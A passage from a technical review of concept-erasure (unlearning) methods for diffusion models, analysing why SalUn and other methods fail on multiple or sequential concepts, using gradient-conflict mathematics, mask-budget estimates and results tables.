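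| Method | UA on the first style, after six requests | Average UA on all six | Retain accuracy after one request | Retain accuracy after six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75% | 91.7% | 77.5% | 13.0% |
| UCE | 98% | 98.0% | 81.4% | 11.3% |
| CA | 40% | 48.2% | 97.2% | 60.5% |
| SalUn | 64% | 77.2% | 85.4% | 60.2% |
| MiM-MU | 100% | 98.5% | 90.9% | 67.5% |

SalUn thus erased most of each style in turn and almost none of any style together. Both proposed causes could explain this, since every run in a sequence has its own mask and its own edit budget. Unsuitable settings could explain it equally well, because every run in a sequence erases a single concept, and Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for such runs. The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because one group ran SalUn in turn and another ran it on all six styles together with different training times. The SalUn scores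 that Cheng and colleagues print for the sequence are almost certainly copied from Zhang and colleagues, since they match to the last digit, including an odd 81.42% among whole numbers.

Cheng and colleagues tested MiM-MU in both settings. UA was about 98% in each, but retain accuracy was 81% when they erased the styles together and 67% when they erased them one after another.

### Erased styles that come back

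SalUn's UA on Abstractionism, the first style removed, was 84% immediately after its removal and 64% after five more requests. The biggest single fall, from 78% to 65%, came with the fourth request. Byzantine, the second style, fell from 81% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues call this the rebound effect and take it as evidence that some edited models never lost the ability to draw the style. The other styles barely changed. Cartoon went from 90% to 87%, Cold Warm went from 84% to 81%, and Ukiyoe rose from 79% to 81%. Changes of two or three points mean little if each score rests on a hundred pictures, as the whole-number percentages suggest. The styles were removed in only one order, so it is also unclear whether Abstractionism and Byzantine came back because they were removed earliest or because they are easier to restore.

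Cheng and colleagues blame the rebound on methods that repair their damage with retained data, and point out that MiM-MU, which does no such repair, kept its UA on every style. Further training on the random selection of pictures gives this explanation some support, since MiM-MU's UA fell only from 97% to 86% in eight epochs, while SalUn's fell from 89% to 13%. But ESD has no retain term either, as they note in their survey of methods, and its UA on the first style still fell from 100% to 75% over the six requests, so retained data can't be the only thing that brings a style back.

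By the end, ESD's model still drew Abstractionism, which was supposed to have been erased, in a quarter of the images prompted for it. It produced the concepts it was meant to keep in only 13% of the images prompted for them. UCE's 98% on the first style means little, because by the end its model could no longer draw most things properly.

Erased concepts do not return in every study. Lee and colleagues found that CA's UA stayed high throughout the sequence while its retain accuracy collapsed. Zhang and colleagues tested the same method on the same benchmark and found nearly the reverse, with a UA of 40% on the first style and a slower loss of everything else. The most likely reason is that the two groups trained CA for different lengths of time. Later runs can restore a concept that was only lightly edited, but heavier editing does more harm to the rest of the model.

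### Damage that builds up

Every method in the table lost accuracy on retained concepts, some abruptly. UCE's retain accuracy fell from 81% to 29% at the second request. EraseDiff, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, held at 89% after two requests and fell to 14% at the third. Zhang and colleagues call this "catastrophic retaining failure". MiM-MU declined more smoothly but still lost 23 points over the sequence, nearly as many as SalUn's 25. Cheng and colleagues describe MiM-MU's pictures of the remaining concepts as nearly identical to the original model's, which is hard to reconcile with a retain accuracy of 67%.

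Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to drift, the distance between the edited weights and the original ones. For CA, drift grew with every request when concepts were erased in turn, but stayed nearly constant when they were erased together, however many there were. To test whether extra training steps explained the difference, they stopped both kinds of run at 99% UA and compared them again. After six concepts, both runs had taken 2,100 steps in total, but the sequential model had still drifted much further.

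To see why distance matters, let $\theta^*$ be the original weights, $\theta_n$ the weights after $n$ requests and $L_r$ the loss on the retained concepts. A second-order approximation gives

$$|L_r(\theta_n)-L_r(\theta^*)|\;\le\;\|\nabla L_r(\theta^*)\|\,\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|+\tfrac12\,\|H\|\,\|\theta_n-\theta^*\|^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Training has already brought the gradient at $\theta^*$ close to zero, so the first term is small. The second grows with the square of the distance. Lee and colleagues also estimated the curvature by nudging the weights at random, and found it tiny near the original model and larger further away. The first few edits may therefore cost little and a later one a great deal.

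The inequality only limits how bad the damage can be; a model could drift a long way in harmless directions. Drift and damage fell together when Lee and colleagues penalised large changes to the weights, which is better evidence that the two are linked. They could not explain why joint training keeps the model so close to the original for the same number of steps.

Wu and colleagues look at how edits add up inside the cross-attention layers, for methods such as UCE that compute each edit with a formula. Let $c$ now be the encoded text of a prompt that has nothing to do with any erased concept, and let $\Delta_i$ be the change that edit $i$ makes to the weights that process it. After $N$ edits, the squared size of the unwanted change is

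$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i c\Big\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_i c\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\langle\Delta_i c,\Delta_j c\rangle .$$

The first sum has one term per edit, and the second has one for every ordered pair of edits, which makes 30 terms for six edits and 9,900 for a hundred. If the edits push in unrelated directions, the pair terms are close to zero and damage grows slowly. If they push the same way, damage grows with the square of the number of edits. Edits that redirect many names to the same replacement, such as "a person" for every erased celebrity, tend to push in similar directions.

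Wu and colleagues erased a hundred celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested whether the model could still draw a hundred others. A classifier recognised those others in 70.6% of the original model's pictures. After the hundred edits, it recognised them in 12.9% with ESD and none with UCE. Some erased names produced noise instead of the intended generic portrait, so a later edit can spoil an earlier erasure without bringing the person back. Wu and colleagues' own method kept recognition at 65.9%, so a long sequence of edits does not always ruin a model.

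### Three, six and ten object classes

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Sculpting Memory* that SalUn erased classes more effectively when it had more of them to erase, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it failed simply because there were too many concepts. They ran SalUn as a baseline for their own method, whose mask changes during training. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagenette, the same ten classes on which Fan and colleagues had tested SalUn. A classifier still recognised the erased classes in 42.6% of the pictures after SalUn erased three classes, 27.8% after six and 22.6% after all ten (UA of 57%, 72% and 77%).

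The averages hide large swings from class to class:

| Class | Still recognised, three erased | Six erased | Ten erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain saw | 41% | 69% | 7% |
| Garbage truck | 64% | 49% | 9% |
| Gas pump | 23% | 34% | 58% |
| Tench | | 1% | 92% |
| English springer | | 13% | 1% |
| Church | | 1% | 1% |
| Average of the other four | | | 14.5% |
| Average of all erased classes | 42.6% | 27.8% | 22.6% |

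The mix of classes explains part of the trend, because the three-class test happened to use difficult ones. But those three classes do not get steadily harder to erase as more classes are added. Their average is 43% in the three-class test, 51% in the six-class test and 25% in the ten-class test. The tench, a fish, almost disappeared when SalUn erased six classes but was nearly unaffected when it erased ten. These swings suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which concepts are erased together, or on chance in training. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs that would separate the two.

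Some of the apparent erasure may be due to weaknesses in the unedited model. Li and colleagues give no scores for that model in these tests, but Forget-Me-Not and MACE, two methods that left most of the ten classes easily recognisable, scored only 23% and 20% on cassette players. Stable Diffusion 1.4 probably draws cassette players badly even before editing, which lowers the ten-class average for every method.

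The results still show that erasure works clearly less well for several concepts than for one. SalUn's UA averaged 99.8% when Fan and colleagues erased these classes one at a time, and none of the tests by Li and colleagues came close to that. A fixed edit budget would most naturally produce a steady decline as the number of concepts rises, but the results do not show one.

Whether this counts against the budget explanation depends on whether Li and colleagues erased the classes together or in turn when they ran the baselines, which they never say explicitly. They write that ESD, in the version that edits the weights outside cross-attention, degraded "through multiple unlearning iterations", which sounds like erasure in turn. Their own method has a loss term meant for sequences, and they note that it does not relearn a class it has forgotten, but they present the method as suitable for both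 settings. The separate class scores do not settle the question either. The tench comes first in their list and has the highest score in the ten-class test, as we would expect from a rebound, but it also comes first in the six-class test, where it scored 1%.

Their own method reduced recognition across the ten classes to 8.4%, but it failed on longer sequences. Lee and colleagues found that over twelve requests the model lost concepts it was meant to keep. In Wu and colleagues' test, which erased a hundred celebrities, the classifier recognised just 0.3% of the people the model should have kept.

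If Li and colleagues erased the classes in turn, SalUn's UA of 77% over ten classes matches its 77% over six styles in Zhang and colleagues' sequence, but is not evidence about joint erasure. If they erased the classes together, SalUn removed most of ten concepts in one run with one mask. The 11% that Cheng and colleagues found would then have more to do with styles, or with the settings they used, than with any general limit on masks.

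## How the gradients of different concepts interfere

Cheng and colleagues suggest gradient cancellation as one reason SalUn failed on six styles. Gradients can conflict at three points, with different effects. While SalUn builds its mask, gradients from different concepts can cancel on a single weight, and the mask then freezes that weight. During training, with or without a mask, a joint step makes less progress on erasing each concept than a separate step for that concept would. The overall forget gradient can also conflict with the retain set's gradient, even when only one concept is being erased. Most published measurements are of conflict between forgetting and retaining, while Cheng and colleagues' explanation requires conflict among the concepts being erased.

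### Dilution and cancellation

Let $L_i$ be a loss that falls as concept $i$ disappears, and $g_i$ its gradient. A small step of size $\eta$ that follows concept $j$ changes the loss of concept $i$ by about

$$\Delta L_i\approx-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j .$$

If the dot product is positive, erasing concept $j$ also helps to erase concept $i$. If the dot product is negative, erasing $j$ works against erasing $i$, and if it is zero, erasing $j$ has no effect on $i$. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses this approximation to analyse how forgetting and retaining interact, but the approximation holds for any two losses.

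A joint run follows the mean of the $N$ gradients, $\bar g=\frac1N\sum_j g_j$. Relative to a step along its own gradient, concept $i$ makes the progress

$$\frac{g_i\cdot\bar g}{\|g_i\|^2}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|^2}.$$

If the gradients have equal length and are at right angles, only the $j=i$ term is nonzero, which leaves $1/N$. With six styles, each gets a sixth of the progress it would make alone. The result is the same if the program works on one concept per step, since each concept then gets one step in $N$.

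For two gradients of equal length at an angle $\varphi$, the formula gives

$$\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}.$$

This is 1 when they point the same way, 0.5 at a right angle, 0.25 at 120° and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

The loss of progress at right angles is called dilution, and it slows erasure. Taking $N$ times as many steps makes up for it, and so does taking a step $N$ times as long, as far as the approximation holds. When the gradients oppose each other exactly, which is called cancellation, their mean is zero and no number of steps will help. At angles between these, such as 120°, erasure of both concepts still progresses, but more slowly than with dilution alone.

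With more concepts, milder conflict is enough for complete cancellation. If every pair of gradients has the same cosine $\rho$, the factor is

$$\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N},$$

which reaches zero at $\rho=-1/(N-1)$. For six concepts that is a cosine of only −0.2, an angle of about 102°. It is also the most conflict that all the pairs can have at once, because anything lower would give the sum of the gradients a negative squared length.

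Lee and colleagues reported that erasing six styles together with Concept Ablation (CA) took seven times as many training steps as erasing one. This looks like dilution, which predicts six times as many. Strong cancellation would have made the joint runs far longer or kept them from finishing. This is only a rough check, because the approximation describes one small step and a run has hundreds.

The optimiser also affects how much progress each concept makes. Many unlearning methods use Adam, which rescales each weight's step so that its size depends little on the size of the gradient. *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses Adam with as many examples in each batch as concepts to erase. If every step had the same total length, averaging $N$ gradients at right angles to each other would leave each concept $1/\sqrt N$ of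 the progress it would make alone, or 41% for six concepts instead of 17%. Adam doesn't fix the total length exactly, so the true figure will vary.

### Cancellation while SalUn builds its mask

The gradients of two concepts can cancel on a weight, just as those of the two cat photographs did in the six-weight example. Suppose the forget set has equally many pictures of two concepts, and the edit budget allows changing only one of two weights, P and Q. The numbers are again invented.

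| Weight | Gradient, concept 1 | Gradient, concept 2 | Absolute value of the average | Average of absolute values | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +9 | −9 | 0 | 9 | 81 |
| Q | +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

SalUn uses the first of the three scores, so it freezes P and lets Q change, although both concepts depend far more on P. Either of the other scores would select P.

This happens only when the opposing gradients are nearly equal in size. With gradients of +9 and −4, P would average 2.5 and still rank above Q. A weight that matters to only one of the concepts, with gradients of +9 and 0, would average 4.5. Cancellation also changes the mask only if it shrinks some averages more than others. SalUn's threshold is the median, so if all the averages shrank equally, the threshold would shrink with them and the mask would stay the same.

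Cancellation between gradients could change SalUn's mask quite a lot even when the concepts don't conflict overall. Two gradients at right angles can have opposite signs on half of the weights, with the agreements and disagreements balancing out. As an idealised case, suppose each concept's gradient on each weight is an independent draw from the same bell curve. With two concepts and a budget of 50%, SalUn would freeze about a quarter of the weights that the average of squared gradients would select. With six concepts, it would freeze about two in five, compared with half for a random mask.

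Real gradients are less evenly spread. Some weights have large gradients for almost any picture and others have tiny ones, so the rankings agree more. Habbati and colleagues found that, for a single class, SalUn's mask is largely the same as one made from squared gradients. Repeating this comparison on a forget set with six styles would show how much cancellation affects the mask there. It would require computing only two masks, without an unlearning run, but no one appears to have published it.

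### Whether freezing those weights does any harm

If SalUn freezes P, it does so because the two gradients on P sum to zero. If training used the same loss as the mask, the gradients on P would also cancel, and P would not move even if it were unfrozen. With one concept per batch, P would move one way and then back. Freezing P therefore doesn't prevent any net change that the first steps of training would have made.

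This applies directly to gradient ascent, which trains on the same loss that Fan and colleagues use to build the mask, but with the sign reversed. Freezing P can do harm when training uses a different loss from the one used to build the mask, or when the conflict on P fades during training.

SalUn usually computes its mask with a different loss from the one it trains with, so on P the training gradients might be +3 and +3 while the mask gradients are +9 and −9. Habbati and colleagues' comparison of correct and random labels suggests such disagreements are fairly common, although many of the weights that moved into or out of the mask may have been close to the median.

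How much the training gradients conflict depends partly on what replaces each concept. *AIM* (2026), a method for making models that handle pictures and text forget particular people, shows this with a formula. It computes a target for the internal features of each forget image, then trains the image-reading part of the model to produce those features. At the original weights, the forget gradient is

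$$g_f=-2\,\mathbb{E}_V\big[J_V^{\top}\Delta z_V\big],$$

where $\Delta z_V$ is the change that image $V$'s features need and $J_V$ describes how they respond to the weights. If the features of different images have to change in unrelated directions, the average tends towards zero. AIM therefore includes a term that makes the changes agree.

Without that term, the model hardly forgot anything. Its answers about the people to be forgotten scored 57.5 for overlap with the reference answers before unlearning, 49.9 after unlearning with the full method, 58.8 without the term, and 59.4 when random targets replaced the shared one. These results come closest to showing that cancellation during training can stop several targets from being forgotten. However, the full method's effect is modest, and each score comes from a single random seed.

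SalUn builds its mask from the ordinary loss, which does not depend on what replaces the styles. Giving all six styles the same replacement could therefore align their training gradients without changing the mask. P would then have a direction to move in, but the mask would restrict it. MiM-MU's success on the six styles is consistent with this, since it has no mask and gives every style the same replacement, but it also differs from SalUn in other ways.

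In the other case, the conflict fades. If concept 1 becomes easier to erase after other weights have changed, its gradient on P might fall from +9 to +1 while concept 2's stays at −9. The sum is then −8, so P should change, but SalUn's mask is fixed and P stays frozen.

Unlearning changes which weights matter. In tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, *AIM* scores each weight by its effect on the image features and compares the scores before and after unlearning. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.61 to 0.66 for the people to forget and 0.67 to 0.79 for the people to keep, where 1 would mean that the pattern had not changed. A mask made at the start is therefore somewhat out of date by the end. Erasure was more complete with Li and colleagues' changing mask, but their method also uses a different loss, which could explain some of the improvement.

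Frozen weights could explain SalUn's poor erasure, but only if the mask freezes key weights that training would otherwise have moved a long way. Cancellation in the mask is not enough by itself. A direct test would be to compute the training gradient on the frozen weights at the start of the run and again later. If it stays small, the mask is not what stops the erasure. Another test would be to rebuild the mask from averaged squared gradients with the same edit budget. If unlearning accuracy (UA) then rose well above 11%, cancellation in the mask would be a large part of the problem.

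### Measurements of conflict between concepts

Cheng and colleagues claim that the gradients of unlike concepts "often conflict", but they give no measurements. No other published work appears to report the cosines between different concepts' gradients when the concepts are erased jointly from a diffusion model. The program already computes these gradients, so measuring the cosines for six styles would take six averages and fifteen dot products.

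*AIM* comes closest to measuring interference between concepts. It compares the gradients of individual images at the first training step, with 15% of the people in the forget set. The cosine similarities between the gradients of forget images were high in every layer, so there was little sign of cancellation. But the method's alignment term is meant to achieve this, so the result is weak evidence about methods without one. The comparison also doesn't separate pairs of pictures of the same person from pairs of different people.

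*FADE* (2026) trains a separate small module to erase each concept from a video generator, then removes what the modules have in common. For each pair of modules, it measures the smallest angle between the sets of directions in which they change the network. The median was 70.2°, compared with 88.8° for random sets of the same size. Van Gogh and Monet were 57.8° apart, and Picasso and Dalí 51.8°, so related concepts do overlap. However, the angles only range from 0° to 90°, so two modules that push in exactly opposite directions would score 0°, the same as two that agree. FADE can erase ten classes almost as well as one, but it trains its modules independently, so this result doesn't show what happens when gradients for different concepts are combined in one update.

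Some developers of erasure methods expect similar concepts to conflict. *TRACE* (2025) mentions interference in early trials when two concepts looked alike, but gives no figures. *HOSE* (2026) predicts that unrelated concepts will have nearly independent directions and related ones will share some, but most of its experiments erase only one concept.

That is nearly the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues suggest. Geometry supports HOSE here, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The gradients of dissimilar concepts should therefore mostly dilute each other, while strong cancellation requires related gradients that point in largely opposite directions. Two similar painters, for example, might depend on the same weights but need different replacements. The six styles in Cheng and colleagues' test range from Byzantine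 to Cartoon, so dilution seems more likely than cancellation during training. Opposite signs on individual weights could still distort the mask.

### Gradient surgery

Conflict between forgetting and retaining is much better documented. *AEGIS* (2026) computes the cosine between the forget and retain gradients in each layer of a diffusion model, averages over the layers, and reports conflict during erasure. *AIM* finds mild conflict, with a mean cosine of about −0.12. In the generative models that *UNO* (2025) tests, the cosine starts near 0.8 and falls as unlearning proceeds. A positive cosine is also a conflict here, because UNO takes both gradients from ordinary losses and unlearning has to raise the forget loss. A step that raises it will also raise the retain loss.

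A common remedy is to remove the part of one gradient that conflicts with the other. The technique comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative. Such conflict does most damage, on its account, when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. Its method, PCGrad, leaves gradients alone if they don't conflict. If they do, it replaces each one with

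$$g_i'=g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j .$$

Gradient surgery projects one gradient, $g_i$, onto the plane at right angles to another, $g_j$. In a network with two weights, for example, the erasing loss might have a gradient of $(-3,4)$ and the retain loss a gradient of $(2,0)$. Their dot product is −6, so following the erasing gradient would damage the retained concepts. Surgery changes $(-3,4)$ to $(0,4)$, which has a dot product of zero with $(2,0)$.

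Surgery slows erasing. The new step lowers the erasing loss by $(-3,4)\cdot(0,4)=16$ times the step size, where the old one would have lowered it by 25 times. In general, surgery keeps $1-\cos^2\varphi$ of the progress, which is nearly 99% at AIM's cosine of −0.12, 36% at −0.8, and zero when the gradients are exactly opposed. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that in directions of a layer's weights where the two gradients conflict strongly enough, any step that improves one objective must worsen the other. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), which also removes the shared part of the gradients, considers whether this might leave too little. It reports nonzero cosines during ImageNet unlearning as evidence that the gradients aren't closely aligned, but closely aligned gradients also have nonzero cosines, such as 0.9.

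Unlearning methods often adjust only the unlearning gradient, not the retain gradient. *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction* (2024) leaves the unlearning gradient unchanged when it is less than 90° from the retain gradient, and otherwise removes the part that conflicts with it. The paper concludes that the resulting step will not impair the model, but this holds only for a small step and only for the retained examples used to compute the retain gradient.

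Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, derive one-sided surgery from a constrained optimization problem. They maximize forgetting while limiting how far the retain loss may rise, and show that the solution amounts to surgery on the unlearning gradient alone. They then approximate this solution to avoid the extra computation.

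Each kind of data to keep adds another gradient that the forgetting update should avoid. *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026) removes the part of the forget gradient that lines up with each of three retain gradients in turn. The order matters because removing the third part can bring back some of the first unless those two retain gradients are at right angles. For language models, SAGO, the method in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026), keeps the forget gradient only for weights where its sign agrees with that of the retain gradient.

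*Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) tries to prevent the conflict instead. It evaluates the forget loss after a trial step, and to a first approximation

$$L_f(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_r)\approx L_f(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r .$$

Minimising the left-hand side therefore favours weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions.

None of these methods deals with conflict among the erased concepts, because they add up the forget gradients before they operate. PCGrad could in principle treat each concept as a task, at the cost of a separate gradient for every concept at every step. But it would do nothing about dilution, since gradients at right angles don't conflict. For two conflicting gradients of equal length it would do surprisingly little as well. Applying the formula to both and adding the results gives

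$$g_1'+g_2'=(1-\cos\varphi)\,(g_1+g_2),$$

which is the original joint step made longer. A larger step size would have the same effect. Surgery changes the direction of the joint step when one gradient is larger than the other, and it can do so when there are more than two.

### Gradient direction rectification

*Machine Unlearning via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting and Multi-stage Objective Optimization*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, applies surgery to both sides. Let $r$ and $f$ be the gradients of the ordinary loss on the retain and forget sets, scaled to length 1, with a cosine of $c$. Unlearning has to lower the first loss and raise the second, so here a positive $c$ means conflict. Rectification replaces the gradients with

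$$f'=f-\alpha c\,r,\qquad r'=r-\beta c\,f,$$

and the update is $(1-\lambda)r'-\lambda f'$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on forgetting. The full method also smooths the gradients over time and chooses a new $\lambda$ at each step.

According to a theorem in the supplement, the rectified update is at least as good as the plain one at both retaining and forgetting for any $\lambda$ of at least $\beta c/(\alpha+\beta c)$. This result is weaker than it looks because the gain can come entirely from a longer step. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, for example, the condition holds and the rectified update is exactly $(1+c)$ times the plain one.

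The theorem also measures forgetting only by the part perpendicular to the retain gradient. This matters most when the method rectifies the forget gradient alone ($\beta=0$), which is an improvement by the theorem's measure for every positive $\lambda$. With UNO's cosine of 0.8 and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the plain update raises the forget loss by 0.1 times the step size. The rectified update favors the retained data so much that it lowers the forget loss by 0.22 times the step size, making the model better at what it is meant to forget.

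The experimental results are better than the theorem. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagenette, the method kept more of the other objects than three older ones and erased about as well:

| Method | Erased object no longer recognised | Kept objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2% | 83.7% |
| ESD | 94.8% | 47.1% |
| UCE | 99.9% | 24.0% |
| CA | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gradient direction rectification | 98.1% | 67.8% |

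It also did best at removing nudity. At the most sensitive setting, a detector flagged 4.1% of its images, compared with 6.8% for ESD and 18.1% for the unedited model.

On classifiers, the method's lead varied. When erasing a tenth of Tiny ImageNet from a ResNet-18, its average gap to a retrained network was 8.87, compared with 14.34 for the next best method. With a vision transformer, the gaps were 1.22 and 1.71. In a face recognition test, a classifier made to forget one person still recognised 71.0% of the test pictures of the other people, close to the retrained network's 73.3% and well above SalUn's 61.7%.

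Another claim rests on very few pictures. For the nine people who look most like the forgotten person, test accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 48.1% for the best rival method. The individual scores are all multiples of a third, which suggests three test pictures per person. The lead would then be three pictures out of 27.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from surgery, because the diffusion version also searches during training for the concepts that the edit damages most and protects them, which could account for much of the better retention. A sensitivity test on CIFAR-10 varied the strength of the rectification, $\alpha$, and the average gap was 2.36 at 0.8, 1.57 at 1.0 and 1.91 at 1.2. Removing the whole conflicting part ($\alpha = 1.0$) therefore worked best of the three, but the test did not include a strength of zero, which would mean no rectification.

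## How a fixed threshold limits the number of editable weights

Cheng and colleagues suggest that SalUn also failed on six styles because a fixed threshold left too few editable weights for each concept. How plausible this is depends first on what the threshold holds constant.

### A fixed value or a fixed share

A program can set the threshold $\gamma$ to a fixed number. Every weight whose gradient is at least that large may then change, so the number of editable weights depends on the gradients. Alternatively, the program can fix the share of editable weights by ranking the gradients and setting $\gamma$ so that, for example, the top half pass.

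The difference matters once a mask has to cover several concepts. Suppose again that each concept's gradient on each weight is an independent draw from the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. For one concept, half of the weights have gradients larger than $0.674\sigma$ in absolute value. The mean of $N$ such gradients has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt N$, because positive and negative draws partly cancel. The share of weights that pass the same value is therefore

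$$P\big(|Z|\ge 0.674\sqrt N\big),$$

where $Z$ is a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. For six concepts the cut-off is 1.65, and about 10% of the weights pass. If the program added the six gradients instead of averaging them, their spread would grow by $\sqrt6$ and 78% would pass.

| Concepts | Fixed value, gradients averaged | Fixed value, gradients added | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
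| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 34% | 63% | 50% |
| 6 | 10% | 78% | 50% |
| 12 | 2% | 85% | 50% |

A fixed threshold would thus severely limit how many weights a method that averages gradients can edit. It would also be arbitrary, since multiplying the loss by a constant would change the number of editable weights. Fan and colleagues avoid both problems in SalUn by setting $\gamma$ to the median, so half of the weights are editable whether the forget set holds one concept or sixty.

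Software settings can still leave fewer weights editable than the mask threshold suggests. RamailoTech's *Train Config*, an undated settings page for a version of SalUn that runs on UnlearnCanvas, lists a mask threshold of 0.5 without specifying whether this is a gradient value or a share of the weights. It is almost certainly a share, because single weights in a network this large rarely have gradients near 0.5, so a cut-off at that value would freeze almost all of them. The default settings also restrict training to the cross-attention layers. Judging by the layer sizes in the first generation of Stable Diffusion, these hold about 44 million of the denoising network's 860 million weights, or 5%. Together, these settings leave at most 5% of the network editable, and probably about half of that.

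If Cheng and colleagues trained SalUn with the same default, it could edit far less than 50% of the network's weights to erase the six styles. This would not show that SalUn had too few editable weights, because MiM-MU succeeded by editing only the cross-attention weights. However, MiM-MU used all of those weights, while a mask would let SalUn edit only some of them.

### Dividing the weights among the concepts

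With a median threshold the budget does not shrink as concepts are added, so the explanation has to rest on how many weights each concept gets. Let $b$ be the edit budget of one run. If $N$ runs choose their weights independently, the share of weights that at least one of them may change is

$$1-(1-b)^N .$$

Six separate masks with a budget of 50% each therefore cover $1-0.5^6$, or 98.4%, of the weights, while one shared mask covers 50%. Dividing the shared mask equally among the six concepts, without overlap, would give each concept 8.3% of the weights.

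This is consistent with SalUn's better results when it erased the six styles one after another. Together, the six runs could have changed nearly the whole network, although the true coverage would be lower because masks for real concepts overlap more than independent masks do. In the joint run, half of the weights kept their original values throughout.

The figure of 8.3%, however, assumes that each weight can help erase only one concept, which SalUn does not require. Changing one weight can help erase several styles at once, and even when the change helps only one, the others may not need that weight to move in a different direction. With the same bell-curve gradients, the shared mask for six concepts contains about 53% of the weights that a mask for any one of them would have selected. A random mask would contain 50%, so the shared mask is badly matched to each concept, but it still gives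 each one much more than 8.3% of the network's weights to edit.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that each concept receives fewer "dedicated updates", but this partly describes dilution, which slows a joint run even if every weight is editable. Showing that the budget of editable weights causes additional harm would require comparing a masked joint run with an unmasked one.

### How much a mask slows training

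The cost of a mask in the early steps is easy to estimate. An ordinary small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\sum_i g_i^2$. With a mask $m$, the sum covers only the editable weights, so the masked step keeps

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\,g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

of the progress. If the mask opens the share $b$ of weights with the largest gradients, and those gradients follow a bell curve, this fraction equals $b+2a\varphi(a)$, where $a$ is the cut-off in standard deviations and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. With Adam, whose steps are roughly the same size for every weight, the mask keeps the sum of the absolute gradients on the editable weights, which is a somewhat smaller share.

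| Edit budget | Progress kept, ordinary steps | Progress kept, equal-sized steps | Progress kept if the mask is unrelated to the training gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 26% | 10% |
| 5% | 28% | 15% | 5% |

These fractions hold for a joint gradient as well as for the gradient of one concept. A median mask that SalUn builds from the mean of six gradients keeps 93% of the progress of the unmasked joint step. Real gradients are more uneven than a bell curve, so the top half probably accounts for even more. SalUn trains with a different loss from the one it uses to build the mask, which lowers the figure. But even a mask unrelated to the training gradient would only double the number of steps, whereas Cheng and colleagues tripled the number of epochs.

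So being able to edit half the weights of a large network is probably enough at the start of training, though it could fall far short if the training gradient is concentrated on the frozen weights. The estimate also applies only to small steps near the original weights. Later in training, further changes to the editable weights may stop helping before the concept is erased, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

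### SalUn with larger and smaller masks

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn with different masks by making a CIFAR-10 classifier forget random training images and by erasing aeroplanes from a small CIFAR-10 image generator. They describe each mask by its "sparsity", the share of weights it freezes, so 90% sparsity means an edit budget of 10%.

In both tasks, small budgets led to too little forgetting and large ones to too much. The generator still produced images of aeroplanes with a budget of 10%, and although it stopped at 90%, its image quality fell. A budget of 50% was a reasonable compromise, and Fan and colleagues kept it as their default but warned that it would not suit every case.

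A budget can therefore be too small even for one class, at least within the 1,000 steps used in both the sweep and the main CIFAR-10 test. By the estimate above, a 10% mask would keep between a tenth and just under half of the progress of an unmasked run. The generator with the smallest mask may only have needed more training, and longer runs at that budget would test this.

Another result from Fan and colleagues goes against the budget explanation. For the classifier, they searched for the best budget at different sizes of forget set, in steps of ten percentage points. The best budget shrank as the forget set grew, but it should have grown if forgetting more always required more editable weights. They argue that a larger forget set has a greater effect on the model, so the mask has to hold back more of the change.

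Forgetting random images is a poor guide to erasing concepts, though. A network retrained without a random tenth of the images still labels about 95% of the removed images correctly, because it has seen many similar pictures. Without a random half, it still labels about 92% correctly. An unlearning method therefore has to erase very little, and the main danger is erasing too much. When SalUn was used to forget a tenth of the images, accuracy on the retained ones was 99.6%. When it was used to forget half, that accuracy fell to 94.3%, compared with 100% for the retrained network. A smaller budget of editable weights guards against this kind of damage, but in the six-style test SalUn erased too little.

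The random images also came from the same ten classes regardless of how many were used, so a larger forget set did not add new concepts that might depend on different weights. The result shows that the best budget need not grow with the amount of data, but it provides little evidence about whether the budget should grow with the number of concepts.

### Ten classes and three groups of layers

Li and colleagues varied the mask while erasing all ten Imagenette classes. This is closer to the case in dispute, although their method has a changing mask and its own loss. They ran it on three groups of weights: the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which process the prompt text; all the cross-attention weights; and the whole denoising network. For each group they tried "sparsity" settings of 20%, 50% and 80%.

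The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier still recognised the erased class. The number in brackets is the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt; higher is better. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match images with text.

| Weights open to the mask | Share of the denoising network | Setting 20% | Setting 50% | Setting 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 2% | 24.3% (27.85) | 20.9% (27.04) | 21.4% (27.32) |
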